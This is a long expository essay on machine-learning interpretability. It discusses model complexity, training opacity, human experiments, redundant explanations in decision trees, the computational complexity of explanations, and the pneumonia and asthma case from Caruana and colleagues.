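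This is a problem for the strong claim that any model past some level of complexity needs a separate explanation, since that claim assumes a single scale of complexity. The problem is most serious for models in the middle, such as a large additive model or a medium-sized tree. It matters less for deep networks, which Räz puts at the difficult end of all four dimensions, so they count as hard to interpret however the dimensions are weighted.

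Räz accepts much of Lipton's challenge, including the point that linear models get harder to grasp as features are added, but he replies that all models do and that interpretability comes in degrees. He rejects Lipton's suggestion that the term "interpretability" may be ill-defined, arguing that mathematicians prove different theorems by different methods and can still check whether each proof works.

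Lipton and Räz disagree more over whether weights mean what they seem to mean. In Lipton's example, a linear model's weight for vaccination may link it with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes features such as old age or infancy. Räz replies that this concerns what the model can teach people about the world, not whether they understand the model. His distinction works for the lender's applicant, who wants to know how the scorecard treated her. It doesn't help a doctor who wants to use the model to find out whether vaccination works, because she could understand the function completely and still draw the wrong conclusion.

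### Complexity in training

Lipton's algorithmic transparency concerns how a model came about. Stein and Raidl examine why this is so hard to understand for neural networks. They call the problem *learning opacity*, meaning that people don't understand how the network's weights change during training. They argue that training is a complex system in the sense used in the natural sciences, and that three of its properties contribute to learning opacity.

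Training usually works by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the network's error. In simplified form, each step changes weight $i$ according to

$$w_i^{(n+1)} = w_i^{(n)} - \epsilon \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i}\bigl(w^{(n)}\bigr)$$

Here $w_i^{(n)}$ is the weight after $n$ steps, $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on the current training example, and $\epsilon$ sets the step size. The fraction measures how fast the error would change if this weight changed slightly while all the others stayed the same.

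One of the three properties is sensitivity to the starting weights. Researchers draw these at random, and the choice of distribution can determine how training goes. Stein and Raidl cite experiments by He and colleagues in which a network failed to learn a task with one distribution but succeeded with another that differed in a single parameter. In work by Glorot and Bengio, a similar change altered the test error rate by up to 12%. This happens partly because some starting weights push units into a range where their output barely responds to changes, so training hardly adjusts the weights involved.

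Another property is feedback. The fraction in the formula depends on all the current weights, so each weight affects how the others change, and those changes alter how the weights affect one another in the next step. Stein and Raidl suggest that this may be why researchers lack a useful theory of how the weights in realistic networks develop. Instead, researchers generalise from experiments, which brings the usual problems of statistical inference. For example, they may design experiments that favour the result they hope for, and others have failed to reproduce some findings.

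Training is also sensitive to the data and their order. In an experiment by Bengio and colleagues, a network learned to recognise rectangles, ellipses and triangles. Its performance on new images depended on whether, and for how long, it first trained on easy examples such as squares and circles. Stein and Raidl also describe work by Koh and Liang, who altered one training image so slightly that people couldn't see the difference. This changed the trained network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

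Full access doesn't remove this kind of opacity. A researcher who has the training code, the settings and the data has a complete and accurate description of the process, and can run it again and watch every weight. But according to Stein and Raidl, she lacks pragmatic understanding, because she can't foresee the broad effects of her choices without running the training. She therefore often has to guess at the settings and correct them by trial and error. The population formula is opaque in the same way, on a smaller scale.

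Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity doesn't result from limited access or human cognitive limits, and that some of it may be irreducible because training wouldn't work without the properties that cause it. The claim about cognitive limits is hard to accept because they define pragmatic understanding as the ability to foresee results without exact calculation, and how much someone can foresee depends on the person's abilities as well as on the process.

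Feedback can't be a sufficient cause either. When gradient descent trains a linear model, the change in each weight also depends on all the other weights, because together they determine the error. Yet this is Lipton's example of a training procedure that people understand. Feedback presumably makes training hard to understand only when combined with the nonlinear steps inside a network.

A trained model and the process that trained it can also differ in complexity. A linear model with 10,000 features is tedious to work through but comes from a training procedure with a provable outcome. A small decision tree is easy to read, but Räz notes that small changes in the training data can produce a different tree. Someone could understand exactly how such a tree classifies patients without knowing why training produced it rather than another.

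### Experiments with people

Experiments can show which kinds of complexity make a model harder for people to follow. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports six experiments on decision sets, the collections of if-then rules described earlier. The researchers recruited 150 people for each experiment through an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed the 367 of those 900 who passed a set of practice questions and stayed attentive. The rules recommended meals or medicines to aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The researchers wrote them by hand to resemble those a machine learning system would produce.

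Participants had to work out a recommendation from the rules, check a recommendation, or decide whether changing one fact about the alien would make a recommendation right or wrong. Lage and colleagues varied the number and length of the rules, how often the same condition appeared, and the number of new concepts, which were combinations of conditions that several rules relied on.

New concepts slowed people down most, each adding about 6 seconds to the time for a correct answer, compared with about 1 second for each extra line. Repeating a condition had no statistically significant effect. Lage and colleagues' text and results table are inconsistent about whether the effect of length was significant for the meals or for the medicines, but the direction was the same for both.

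People took 8 to 13 seconds longer to answer when the researchers named a combination of conditions as a new concept and defined it separately than when the rules spelled it out each time. A network's hidden units are also new concepts that a reader has to keep in mind, and they may have no familiar meaning, whereas the concepts in the experiment had definitions in everyday words.

None of these kinds of complexity had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think participants therefore took longer when a task was difficult. They also excluded people who failed the practice questions. The experiment therefore measures how much complexity slows down people who can already do the task, but can't show when people start to fail.

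To measure how often people fail to follow a model, Slack and colleagues paid 1,000 people with at least a high school education to run three models by hand: a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear model whose output is converted to a probability) and a small neural network. They analysed the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried to answer correctly. The data were artificial, with two to five features, and simple enough for every type of model to classify the test cases perfectly. Participants first worked out a model's output for one input. They then had to say what the output would be if one feature changed, without space to redo the calculation. Guessing would be right half the time on each question.

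| Model | Right answer for the original input | Right answer for the changed input | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The 54% for networks was not significantly different from guessing. On the original input, the difference between networks and logistic regression wasn't significant either. Slack and colleagues suggest this may be because they presented both as similar worksheets of multiplications and additions. If so, people had as much trouble running a linear model as a network, and the linear model's advantage appeared only when they had to reason about a change. This fits Räz's account, since the effect of changing one input in a linear model depends on a single weight.

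The results are less clear about whether the number of operations explains the difficulty. People took longer as the number rose, sometimes more than 30 minutes for a network, but their accuracy clearly fell only for decision trees. Slack and colleagues found no clear trend in accuracy for logistic regressions or networks, perhaps because they tested a narrow range of sizes. Every network also needed more operations than any logistic regression, so the effect of size is hard to separate from that of model type.

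In another experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2017) used models that predict house prices. According to Lage and colleagues' summary, people were worse at predicting a model's output when the explanation was longer or when they couldn't see inside the model, even after they had seen many examples of its predictions.

All these models are tiny by current standards. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with anything over 100 operations, and the lender's ensemble needs up to 3,000 tests for one applicant. If people fail at this scale, they will also fail to work through a language model with billions of parameters. The experiments therefore support premise 1 if understanding a model means being able to run it by hand.

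They support it much less if understanding means something else. Slack and colleagues treat the ability to do their tasks as a minimum for an interpretable model, but someone might understand a model in useful ways without being able to do them. A person who noticed that the small network depends almost entirely on *a* could answer most questions about it without doing the calculations. The participants were members of the public who spent minutes on each model with little more than a calculator, whereas an engineer may spend months studying a model and can run it on a computer as often as she likes. She could find out how a network responds to a changed input by running it again, as the lender can with its ensemble. Participants did no better than chance on that question.

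## Why simple models can need explaining too

Complexity can make a model hard to understand, but simple models might need explaining too. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' table marks decision trees and linear regression "Not needed", which implies that simple enough models don't require explanation methods. Joao Marques-Silva and several other computer scientists disagree. They argue that someone can follow every test in a small decision tree and still lack a good answer to why it made a particular prediction.

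### Sufficient reasons and redundant paths

Their argument rests on a precise idea of a good answer. A *sufficient reason* for a prediction is a set of the case's feature values that fixes the prediction whatever the other features are. If $f$ is the model and $v$ is the case, a set $S$ of features is a sufficient reason when

$$f(x) = f(v) \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ that agrees with } v \text{ on the features in } S$$

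All the features always form a sufficient reason, but a long and unhelpful one. A sufficient reason is *irreducible* if leaving out any of its features would make it insufficient. An irreducible reason is not always the smallest one. For example, if a model outputs "yes" when A holds or when B and C both hold, then a case with all three has two irreducible reasons, {A} and {B, C}.

*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) uses a small tree to show that a reader may not see such a reason. Suppose a lender accepts people who own a home (A) and have a permanent job (B), and also people who have savings (C) and a guarantor (D). The model is "(A and B) or (C and D)". As a tree, it tests A first, then B for those who own a home. It accepts anyone with both and tests everyone else for C and then D. The tree has only six tests, with C and D each appearing twice, once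 for people who don't own a home and once for homeowners without a permanent job.

Take an applicant who owns a home, has no permanent job, and has savings and a guarantor. Her path through the tree lists four conditions: A=1, B=0, C=1 and D=1. But C=1 and D=1 are sufficient. To confirm this, a reader can look at the four paths that end in refusal:

- A=0, C=0
- A=0, C=1, D=0
- A=1, B=0, C=0
- A=1, B=0, C=1, D=0

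Every path that ends in rejection requires C=0 or D=0, so nobody with both savings and a guarantor can be rejected. The other two conditions on the applicant's path are therefore redundant, and they could mislead her. She might think that she would lose the loan if she sold her home, or even that not having a permanent job helped her.

The gap grows with the number of pairs. If the lender accepts anyone who has both items from any of $k$ pairs, a path can contain $2k$ conditions even though two are enough. With ten pairs, a path can have 20 conditions, and a tree built the same way has 1,024 refusal paths to check.

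Izza and colleagues also give a procedure for shortening a path. It drops one condition at a time and checks whether a path with a different prediction has become reachable. If so, it puts the condition back. In the example, dropping A=1 and B=0 makes no refusal path reachable. Dropping C=1 would include applicants without savings, some of whom the lender refuses, so C=1 has to stay, and so does D=1.

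Training the smallest possible tree doesn't always avoid the problem, as Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least one of ten warning signs. Whichever sign the tree tests first, the applicant is refused if it is present, and the tree must check the other nine if it is absent. So every tree for this rule, including the smallest, which has just ten tests, has a path with nine "no" answers followed by a "yes", although the "yes" alone is enough for a refusal.

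Some trees have no redundancy. For example, in a tree that outputs "yes" when exactly one of A and B holds, both conditions matter on every path. But the 2022 paper shows that a tree avoids redundancy only if every condition on every path is needed to guarantee that path's prediction, and argues that trained trees are very unlikely to meet this requirement.

### Redundancy in trained trees

In the 2020 paper, Izza and colleagues trained trees on public datasets with two tools. One comes from the company Interpretable AI and aims to produce readable trees, which they limited to six levels. The other, Incremental Tree Induction (ITI), had no such limit. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the six-level trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees were redundant. The results varied widely between datasets:

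| Dataset | Redundant paths, six-level tree | Redundant paths, ITI tree | Unnecessary conditions on an average redundant path (six-level / ITI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 86% of 22 | 65% of 29 | 45% / 30% |
| Lending | 73% of 23 | 69% of 254 | 25% / 25% |
| Adult | 33% of 42 | 75% of 255 | 25% / 22% |
| Pendigits | None of 61 | 25% of 469 | – / 11% |

They also report that in some trees the redundant paths cover up to 98% of the "feature space", and conclude that such trees can't give a succinct explanation for most cases. However, this measure weights every possible combination of feature values equally, including combinations that no real person has, so it doesn't show how many actual applicants would get a redundant path.

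Deep trees had longer redundant paths. In one example from the 2022 paper, a path had 40 tests, while five or six features were sufficient. This comparison somewhat overstates the redundancy, because it compares tests with features, and a deep tree may test the same feature several times. For the "adult" dataset, the paper contrasts a path of 16 tests with a reason of eight features. But that dataset has only 12 features, so at most four of the features on the path were unnecessary. The rest of the gap comes from repeated tests on the same feature, which a reader can merge, for example by turning "over 30" and "under 50" into "between 30 and 50".

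Even the small trees that people use as models of clarity can contain redundant paths. Izza and colleagues list 24 examples from textbooks, surveys and other publications, and every one has at least one such path. They also looked at methods that search for the best small tree. One of these, which Rudin helped to develop, produced a tree with four tests and five paths for the COMPAS data. Three of the paths were redundant, and a third of the conditions on each of those three were unnecessary.

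### Decision lists

In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) extend the argument to decision lists. A decision list is an ordered series of if-then rules, and the first rule whose conditions a case meets determines the prediction. They call a model *comprehensible* if a person can find an irreducible sufficient reason for a prediction by inspecting the model, without automated help. They argue that even models reputed to be interpretable fail this standard, and so "must be explained".

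A redundant path in a tree is at least a sufficient reason. In a decision list, the rule that produced the prediction may not be sufficient at all. Suppose a lender uses this list:

1. If the applicant has missed a payment and has no guarantor, refuse.
2. If the applicant has savings, accept.
3. Otherwise, refuse.

An applicant with savings, a guarantor and no missed payments gets the loan under rule 2. But savings alone aren't a sufficient reason, because rule 1 rejects some applicants who have savings. A sufficient reason must also include a fact that prevents rule 1 from applying, such as having no missed payments.

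Later rules can also change which reasons are sufficient. Suppose the lender inserts a rule after rule 2 that accepts anyone with no missed payments. Having no missed payments is now a sufficient reason by itself, because anyone who has none can't be refused under rule 1 and will be accepted under either rule 2 or the new rule. The rule that accepted the applicant mentions only savings, which are not part of this reason.

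Marques-Silva and Ignatiev suggest a way to find a correct reason by hand. The reader starts with the conditions of the rule that applied and, for each earlier rule with a different prediction, adds one of that rule's conditions that the case failed. As the inserted rule shows, the resulting reason can still be longer than necessary. They conjecture that, for any fixed procedure a person could follow by hand, someone could construct a list of rules for which it gives a longer reason than necessary.

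Their claim that most people couldn't find irreducible reasons by inspection is plausible for long lists and deep trees, but they support it with examples rather than an experiment. The experiments in which people ran small models by hand don't test it either, because nobody asked the participants for sufficient reasons.

### How hard it is to answer questions about a model

If people need a computer to find these reasons, it matters how much work the computer has to do. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared three classes of model by the difficulty of answering three questions about a prediction:

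- What is the smallest number of features one would have to change to get a different prediction?
- What is the smallest sufficient reason?
- If some features are fixed, how many of the possible combinations of the others lead to a "yes"?

They also asked whether a given set of features is sufficient, which is an easier question. All their models take yes-or-no features and return "yes" or "no". The first class is free binary decision diagrams, which include decision trees but also allow branches to rejoin. The second is perceptrons, linear models that return "yes" when a weighted sum reaches a threshold. The third is multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network.

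Computer scientists sort problems into classes by how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. A problem is in P if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as the square or the cube. It is in NP if a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer that quickly, even if finding the proof takes much longer. For example, anyone who has found a small change to an input that reverses a model's prediction can prove it by running the model once on the changed input. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for one would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

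Three other classes appear in the results. For problems in coNP, a computer can quickly check a proof of a "no" answer. For example, one counterexample proves that a set of features isn't sufficient. Problems in $\Sigma_2^p$ would be in NP if a computer could solve any NP problem instantly. #P contains problems of counting solutions, and computer scientists generally believe its hardest problems are harder than those in the other classes.

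Barceló and colleagues obtained these results, where "complete" always means among the hardest in the class:

| Question | Decision trees and diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Is this set sufficient? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Number of combinations that give "yes" | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

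The table mostly supports the common ranking of neural networks as the hardest models to understand. If the classes really are different, neural networks are harder than trees on every question and harder than linear models on every question except counting.

Whether a linear model or a tree is easier to explain depends on the question. The smallest sufficient reason, meaning the smallest set of feature values that guarantees the decision, is easier to find in a linear model because its features have a fixed order of importance. Suppose a lender gives 5 points for a home, 3 for a permanent job, 2 for savings and 1 for a guarantor, and accepts anyone with at least 6. For an applicant with all four, the home alone guarantees only 5 points, but the home and the job together guarantee 8, so the smallest sufficient reason has two features. If the two features with the largest weights hadn't been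 enough, no other pair would have been. A tree has no such order, because the importance of one condition depends on the others.

Counting is easy in a tree because its paths divide the possible inputs into separate groups. In the tree for "(A and B) or (C and D)", the path A=1, B=1 leaves C and D open and so covers four combinations. The path A=0, C=1, D=1 covers two, and the path A=1, B=0, C=1, D=1 covers one. The lender therefore accepts 7 of the 16 combinations. A linear model has no such groups, and with large weights it can be very hard to count the combinations that reach the threshold. Barceló and colleagues add that counting becomes easy when the weights are small whole numbers, and that a computer can always approximate the count well for a linear model. On standard assumptions, neither is true of neural networks.

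Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that even deciding whether any change of features would reverse a decision list's prediction can be NP-complete. A list can begin with many rules, each of which refuses anyone who fails a particular requirement, and end with a rule that accepts everyone else. Finding out whether a refused applicant could ever be accepted then means determining whether any combination of features meets all the requirements at once, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

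These results concern how the work grows across a whole class in the worst case, so they don't rank individual models. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) stresses that worst-case hardness doesn't always cause trouble in practice, and points to programs that routinely solve large instances of problems that are hard in theory. For trees, if the user will accept an irreducible reason that may not be the smallest, Izza and colleagues' procedure finds one in polynomial time. Removing the redundancy from a whole six-level tree took 0.06 seconds on average.

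Barceló and colleagues also asked whether deeper networks are harder to explain. Their proofs for neural networks hold even for networks with only a few layers, so the classes in the table can't separate shallow networks from deep ones. They turned to a finer theory, parameterised complexity, which treats one part of a problem as small and measures how the work grows with the rest. Here the small part is the number of features that may change. They proved that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, assuming that a standard series of complexity classes gets harder at each step. The proof applies only to networks whose weights have few digits.

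This result supports treating depth as a source of difficulty separate from size, since both groups include networks of any width. But it covers only one question and compares networks of very different depths, so it doesn't show that adding a few layers makes a network harder to explain.

### In defence of interpretable models

Defenders of interpretable models can accept all these proofs and still reject the conclusion that such models "must be explained". A redundant path accurately describes how the tree reached its prediction. Everyone who meets its conditions gets the same result, and a reader can confirm this without trusting any other software. The path would be false only if it were taken as a claim that every condition was necessary.

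Small trees also limit the redundancy, because a path in a six-level tree has at most six conditions, of which at most five can be unnecessary. The measurements suggest that one or two usually are. In some trees the redundancy is also easy to see. Anyone who reads nine answers of "no warning sign" followed by one "yes" can tell that the "yes" led to the refusal.

Whether a simple model needs explaining also depends on what "interpretable" means. Izza and colleagues say that trees aren't interpretable if interpretability means succinct explanations, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's definition of comprehensibility is even stricter. *Stop Explaining Black Box Models and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, a Society of Petroleum Engineers article about Rudin's views, describes interpretability as domain-specific. On that view, a model may be interpretable because its form makes it useful to someone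 or respects known facts, such as physical constraints. A doctor might find a tree's form useful even if some of its paths are longer than necessary.

This defence works against the claim that trees aren't interpretable, but less well against the claim that a person with an interpretable model never needs an explanation method. The applicant with savings and a guarantor may want to know whether she can sell her home without losing the loan. Her path is accurate, but it doesn't answer her question. She can answer it in this tree by checking four refusal paths, but with ten pairs she would have to check 1,024.

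The lender could also help her by writing the model as a shorter rule. "Accept anyone with a home and a permanent job, or with savings and a guarantor" makes both sufficient reasons for acceptance obvious. But if the lender has only the trained tree, someone has to derive the rule from it, and a procedure for doing so is a post-hoc explanation method in the broad sense.

### What kind of method a simple model needs

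Rudin's best-known objection to explanation methods is that they can't be completely faithful to the model. According to SPE, she thinks they only guess at what a black box is doing. This objection doesn't apply to a sufficient reason that a program computes from the model itself. For example, "Everyone with savings and a guarantor gets the loan" is exactly true of the lender's tree. It can be true without reproducing the whole tree because it makes no claim about people who lack savings or a guarantor.

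Marques-Silva contrasts such reasons with LIME and SHAP, which ignore how the model works inside and don't guarantee that their explanations are logically correct. LIME would approximate the tree with a linear model, but no linear model with a threshold can match this tree for all 16 combinations of features. SHAP values, however, can be computed exactly here. If all 16 combinations are equally likely, the base value is 7/16, or about 44%. For the same applicant, SHAP assigns about +7 percentage points to owning a home, −14 to having no permanent job, and +32 each to having savings and a guarantor.

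These values are correct as averages over the orders in which one might learn her features. But she couldn't tell from them that her savings and guarantor are enough to get her the loan, and because of the +7 she might keep a home that makes no difference to the decision. The problem in this case is that SHAP measures something other than what she asked about, not that it approximates poorly.

Exact sufficient reasons also have weaknesses. They must hold whatever the other features are, even in impossible combinations, so a reason may include a condition that matters only for people who couldn't exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Izza and colleagues describe a way to exclude such cases, but someone has to specify them. A prediction may also have many irreducible reasons. Izza and colleagues trained a tree on the coil2000 dataset and found 39 for one of its paths,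 each with two to four features. A lender that gives an applicant only one reason could choose the one that suits the lender best.

A simple model can therefore need a method that computes an exact answer to a particular question, such as which features are sufficient or what would have to change. It doesn't need a simpler model to stand in for it, as Lundberg and Lee say a complex model does. Whether someone needs the exact method depends on their question. An applicant can see which tests the tree applied to her by following her path, but she may need a computer to find out which of her circumstances she can safely change.

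## What the explanation is needed for

The applicant who wonders whether she can sell her home without losing her loan needs to know something about the lender's model. But a colleague of the loan officer can use the same model to forecast next year's bad debts without explaining any of its decisions. So the claim that a model needs explaining is incomplete unless we specify who needs the explanation and what for. Premise 2 of the argument fills this gap with the condition that someone has a purpose that *requires* understanding the model. This condition is demanding, because someone who could achieve the same purpose by testing the model might welcome an explanation but wouldn't need one.

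### Incomplete problems

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, begin with systems they think need no explanation, such as software that places advertisements, sorts post by postal code or helps aircraft avoid collisions. These need none either because a bad result has no serious consequences, or because people have studied the problem and tested the system in use so thoroughly that they trust it even though it isn't perfect. Aircraft collisions are serious, so high stakes alone don't create a need for explanation.

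On their account, the need arises when the formal statement of a problem leaves out something that matters. A developer might train a clinical system to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. A lender might want a fair model but be unable to specify everything fairness involves. The designers of a self-driving car can't list every situation in which it might fail. Someone who sees how the system reaches its results may notice what was left out.

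Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish this incompleteness from uncertainty. Engineers may be unsure where a missile is, but they can quantify that uncertainty and account for it. When a problem is incompletely specified, there may be a bias that nobody is measuring.

Suppose a post office uses a neural network to read postcodes, and a lender uses a network of the same size and complexity to decide loan applications. Only the lender has a reason to look beyond the measured errors. Postal workers check 10,000 envelopes by eye and find 50 mistakes, an error rate of 0.5%. If the network sorts a million letters a day and each mistake costs €1 to correct, its mistakes cost about €5,000 a day. The manager can compare this with the cost of human sorters, and if handwriting changes, the next check will show any rise in errors. The lender can count the borrowers who fail to repay, but it never learns which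 of the people it refused would have repaid, so its measured errors leave out the people who were wrongly refused loans.

Doshi-Velez and Kim attribute the need for explanation to incompleteness in the problem, not to the model's complexity. A linear model with three features may therefore need just as much scrutiny as a deep network, though complexity makes that scrutiny harder. They also call explanations only one of the ways to make such gaps visible. People may be able to find what is missing through better data or more realistic tests instead.

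### Reliability as a substitute for understanding

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) uses *reliabilism* to mean the view that good evidence of a model's performance can make understanding the model unnecessary. He credits the ethicist Alex John London with first applying this view to machine learning in medicine, in 2019.

London compared models with medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. They were justified in using these drugs because they had evidence that the drugs worked. Plausible explanations have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed this was false. London concluded that where medical knowledge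 is this incomplete, choosing a less accurate model because it is simpler puts patients at risk.

He wanted regulators to approve each model for a specific task, much as they approve a drug for a specific condition, and he wanted hospitals to compare it with standard care in trials that measure what happens to patients. He wasn't asking doctors to trust a developer's accuracy figures.

Grote objects that the results of drug trials often carry over to ordinary practice, whereas a model may fail at another hospital in the same city because that hospital uses different cameras or treats different patients. He cites a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists during training. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images that the model couldn't grade.

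This is a good reason not to rely on a single trial, but it gives little support to the demand for understanding. Nobody could have discovered the lighting in a Thai hospital by studying the model's parameters. People found the problem by using the model there. Grote himself says that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well in new conditions. His better example is a study of models that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Many of them relied on features such as text on the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. A hospital that knew this could predict, before trying such a model on any patients, that it would fail on the hospital's own X-rays.

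Computational reliabilism is a broader version of the view. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed it for computer simulations, and Durán and Karin Jongsma later applied it to medicine. According to Grote, they hold that four kinds of evidence can justify a doctor in believing a model's output: checks that the system works correctly, tests of whether its results hold when conditions change, its record of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Transparency may help, but it isn't enough for trust.

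Grote finds these conditions promising but vague, since they set no threshold for how accurate or robust a medical model has to be. He also criticises the formal definition, on which a reliable model is more likely to be correct than an unreliable one. If a hospital's old model was right 55% of the time, a new one that was right 58% of the time could count as reliable. Expert knowledge also may not fully replace understanding, because an expert who judges whether a prediction makes medical sense often has to know which facts about the patient it was based on.

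### The asthma case

The best-known reply to reliabilism comes from a mid-1990s project that Caruana, Lou and colleagues recounted in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

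The researchers were also testing a method that produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but when asked about the rule, they said it was probably a true pattern in the data. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that these patients probably also noticed breathing problems early and sought help sooner. Their treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

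Accuracy on test data couldn't reveal the danger, because the patients in the test data had received the same special care. If $x$ is what the model knows about a patient and $t$ is the treatment, then

$$P(\text{death} \mid x) = \sum_t P(t \mid x)\, P(\text{death} \mid x, t)$$

The model estimates the risk averaged over the treatments that such patients usually get. A doctor considering sending a patient home needs to know the risk for one treatment, staying at home.

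A model can predict risk accurately for test patients and still lead to harmful decisions. Suppose that 95% of patients with asthma go to intensive care, where 4% die, and 5% stay at home, where 24% die. Their overall death rate is 5%, so a model that predicts 5% is exactly right about the test patients. In one of the project's datasets, about 11% of patients died, so 5% would look like a low risk. But if hospitals sent 1,000 patients with asthma home because of that prediction, about 240 would die instead of 50, assuming that those who had stayed at home before were otherwise similar to the rest.

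The uncorrected model is wrong only for deciding whom to admit. Caruana points out that an insurance company could rightly use it to forecast deaths and costs, since those depend on the care patients actually get.

The researchers inferred that the neural network had learned the asthma pattern because the rule-based model had learned it from similar data. They never saw the pattern in the network. They knew how to fix the problem, for example by removing asthma from the data or retraining the network without asthma patients. They rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else might need fixing. It might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, if pregnant women also received extra care. They chose logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

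They were right to worry about other patterns. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model that also included a few pairs of features to data on 14,199 of the project's patients. The model's curves showed that chest pain and chronic lung disease also seemed to lower the risk of death, and Caruana reports the same for heart disease. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, received faster and more aggressive care. The old rule-based model had no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so reading its rules could not have revealed those two patterns.

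The problem therefore came to light through an interpretable model rather than a post-hoc explanation of the network. LIME and SHAP didn't exist in the 1990s, but either might also have shown that asthma reduced the network's estimate of risk.

London responded that this case shows the importance of understanding the data and testing a model on the exact decision it will be used for. He was right that the fault lay in the data, but testing a decision to send patients home requires sending some of them home. The project's next step was a clinical trial, in which patients with asthma could have died before anyone noticed the problem. Reading the rule revealed the problem without putting anyone at risk. Drug developers also screen out dangerous compounds before testing them on people, so even someone who regards trials as the final authority has a reason to want some understanding beforehand.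 The case is good support for premise 2, although what the researchers needed to understand was the pattern in the data, and they did so without opening the network.

### Comparing the strategies in medicine

Grote compares post-hoc explanation, reliabilism and interpretable design by how well they serve two purposes: making sure that a model will work outside the conditions in which it was trained, and helping doctors make good decisions with it. Among post-hoc methods, he concentrates on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a prediction.

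| Strategy | Making sure the model works elsewhere | Helping doctors decide |
|---|---|---|
| **Post-hoc explanation** | Can expose obvious errors, such as reliance on text in an X-ray, but covers only one case at a time | Shows doctors where to look but not what to see there |
| **Reliabilism** | Encourages trials and checks, but the results may not carry over to another hospital | In London's version, leaves doctors to defer to the model |
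| **Interpretable design** | Lets developers check that the model uses medically relevant features | Makes it easier to notice when a prediction rests on bad reasons |

Grote favours interpretable design, including networks with some interpretable parts. His main example is a network that assesses breast lesions by comparing regions of a mammogram with typical examples it has learned. He admits that researchers did not yet know whether this reduces diagnostic errors, so the last row describes his expectations more than measured results.

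He also says that if interpretable models turned out to be less accurate, the choice might depend on values. He would prefer a stable model that people understand reasonably well to one that performs very well under some conditions and fails badly under others. A hospital might reasonably choose differently if the less interpretable model saved many more lives and the hospital could monitor its failures.

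Some users give up accuracy for understanding. Nautilus reports that Dmitry Malioutov, a researcher at IBM, offered an insurance company a neural network and a less accurate set of rules, and the company chose the rules even though every percentage point of accuracy mattered to it. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* defends interpretability partly because doctors may have the same preference. An accurate system that doctors refuse to use helps nobody, so designers have to take the preference seriously. But the preference doesn't show that doctors need to understand the model to treat patients well. They might change their minds after seeing good results from a trial.

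### Understanding the world through a model

Scientists seem to have the clearest need to understand their models, because they want to know why things happen as well as to predict them. But Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to understanding the world through a model is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent, rather than the model's complexity.

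She begins with a very simple model, Thomas Schelling's simulation of segregated neighbourhoods. Two kinds of counters sit on a board, and a counter moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated. Anyone can follow the rules, but they show only how segregation *could* arise from people's individual preferences. To use the simulation to explain segregation in real cities, researchers needed evidence that people there have such preferences and act on them, and they didn't get that evidence until years later.

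Sullivan then compares neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One identifies melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so she thinks the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Another network, called Deep Patient, uses medical records to predict which of 78 conditions a patient will develop. It was unexpectedly poor at predicting one form of diabetes. Its developers suspected that because doctors often test for diabetes at routine check-ups, the frequency of tests didn't help to identify the patients at risk. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests instead of the development of disease. She thinks it provides less understanding than the melanoma network because its link to the causes of disease is less certain.

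Räz and the philosopher Claus Beisbart agree that the link matters, but deny that this makes understanding the network unimportant. Sullivan's comparison varies the evidence while keeping the opacity the same, so it can't show what a less opaque network would add.

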